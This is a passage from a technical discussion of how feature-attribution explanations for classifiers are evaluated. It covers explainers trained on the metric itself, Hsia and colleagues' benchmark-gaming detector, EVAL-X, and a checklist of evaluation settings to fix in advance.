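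Schinagl and colleagues trained AHA on one set of images and tested it on another, which guards against memorizing images but not against exploiting the metric. An explainer could still learn which patches confuse the classifier when blacked out, whether or not they contain evidence for the class. Schinagl and colleagues recognized a similar danger with individual pixels, so they trained on larger regions and varied the grid. Their refined version of AHA, which takes a few more training steps on each test image using the same metric, scores even higher, at 0.756, but they report no ROAD or MAS score for it.

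A held-out metric, one not used to build the explainer, is most useful when it doesn't share the training metric's weaknesses. MAS is a poor check because it is very similar to insertion and deletion. ROAD fills in removed pixels differently but still removes them in order of importance. Song and colleagues found that blurring a heatmap usually improves its ROAD score, and AHA's training penalizes isolated peaks, which probably makes its heatmaps smoother. Schinagl and colleagues report that AHA's heatmaps match the outlines of objects well, but a classifier may rely on the background.

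In their most informative check, they fine-tuned the classifier on images in which a small white circle always accompanied sunglasses. AHA, which had been trained on the original classifier, at first missed the circle. After a few steps of refinement against the new classifier, its heatmap shifted toward the circle. Optimizing the metric can therefore lead an explainer to the right feature, although the evidence is a few example images.

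### Raising the score without changing the explanation

A developer who controls the model can raise the score more easily. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) gave a text classifier a detector that recognizes whether a text is whole, has had its explanation removed, or consists only of the explanation. Whole texts go to the original classifier. For the other two, the system reports almost no confidence in the original class if the explanation is missing and full confidence if only the explanation is left.

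On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the F1 score on whole reviews. Randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with the detector, while LIME, the best explainer without it, scored 0.38. The trick can mislead an evaluator who compares complete systems, each with its own model and explainer, but not one who tests every explainer on the same fixed model.

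Using a separate evaluator model didn't solve the problem. Hsia and colleagues tested EVAL-X, the benchmark that trains its own model on randomly masked inputs, with explanations made of the ten words in each review most typical of the predicted label. They found these words using word counts from the training data and used the classifier only to get its prediction. EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy from ten words and 92.4% from a hundred, compared with the classifier's 92.5% on whole reviews. Such words are evidence about the label, but they would be the same for any classifier that made the same prediction.

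Hsia and colleagues argue that optimizing for a good benchmark produces real progress, as it did with image-recognition accuracy. By that standard, a high deletion score from an explainer trained on deletion shows that it finds deletion orders that lower the prediction quickly. This is useful to someone who wants such orders, but it is weak evidence that the explainer is more faithful than a rival that never trained on the metric. The evidence is stronger if the explainer also leads with a different filler, on a test of a different claim, and on a test with a planted feature. Evaluators should choose these checks before seeing any results, and replace them once developers start training on them.

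### What to fix in advance

An evaluator with enough settings to choose from can often find one that favors a preferred explainer. Fixing the settings before scoring any explainer prevents this, and publishing them lets others repeat the test. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, which includes the exact output being explained, the baseline, the random seeds and any known failure modes. A comparison of explainers also needs the following:

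- The question. State whether the explanation claims to be necessary, to be sufficient or to predict the size of changes, and why that claim suits the intended use. Name one main metric that tests it, and list the others as checks.
- The removal order. Report MoRF and LeRF separately even if the main score combines them, because a combined score hides conflicts between necessity and sufficiency.
- The baseline. Give the exact replacement value or procedure, and say whether any explainer uses the same one. Picard and colleagues show that the best explainer can depend on it even in a linear model.
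- The sizes. List every explanation size and how the evaluator weights them. Include a rule for ties, since some heatmaps in *Attribution Through the Decoder* gave exactly zero to as many as half of the pixels, which leaves their order arbitrary.
- The model copy. Say whether the scores come from the original model, a retrained one or a fine-tuned copy, and how far the copy agrees with the original on whole and masked inputs. Duan and colleagues found that rankings varied between models but were stable across checkpoints of one training run.
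- The uncertainty. Report the number of inputs and random draws, and an interval for the difference between each pair of explainers on the same inputs. Repeat the comparison with a second reasonable baseline, and if two explainers swap places, report that their order depends on the baseline.

Other settings matter too. Selbæk and Hammer, for example, report using 50 random perturbations at 0.2 standard deviations for infidelity, and 50 random subsets containing 30% of the features for Faithfulness Correlation. Without such details, another researcher can't tell whether a different ranking comes from the explainers or the settings.
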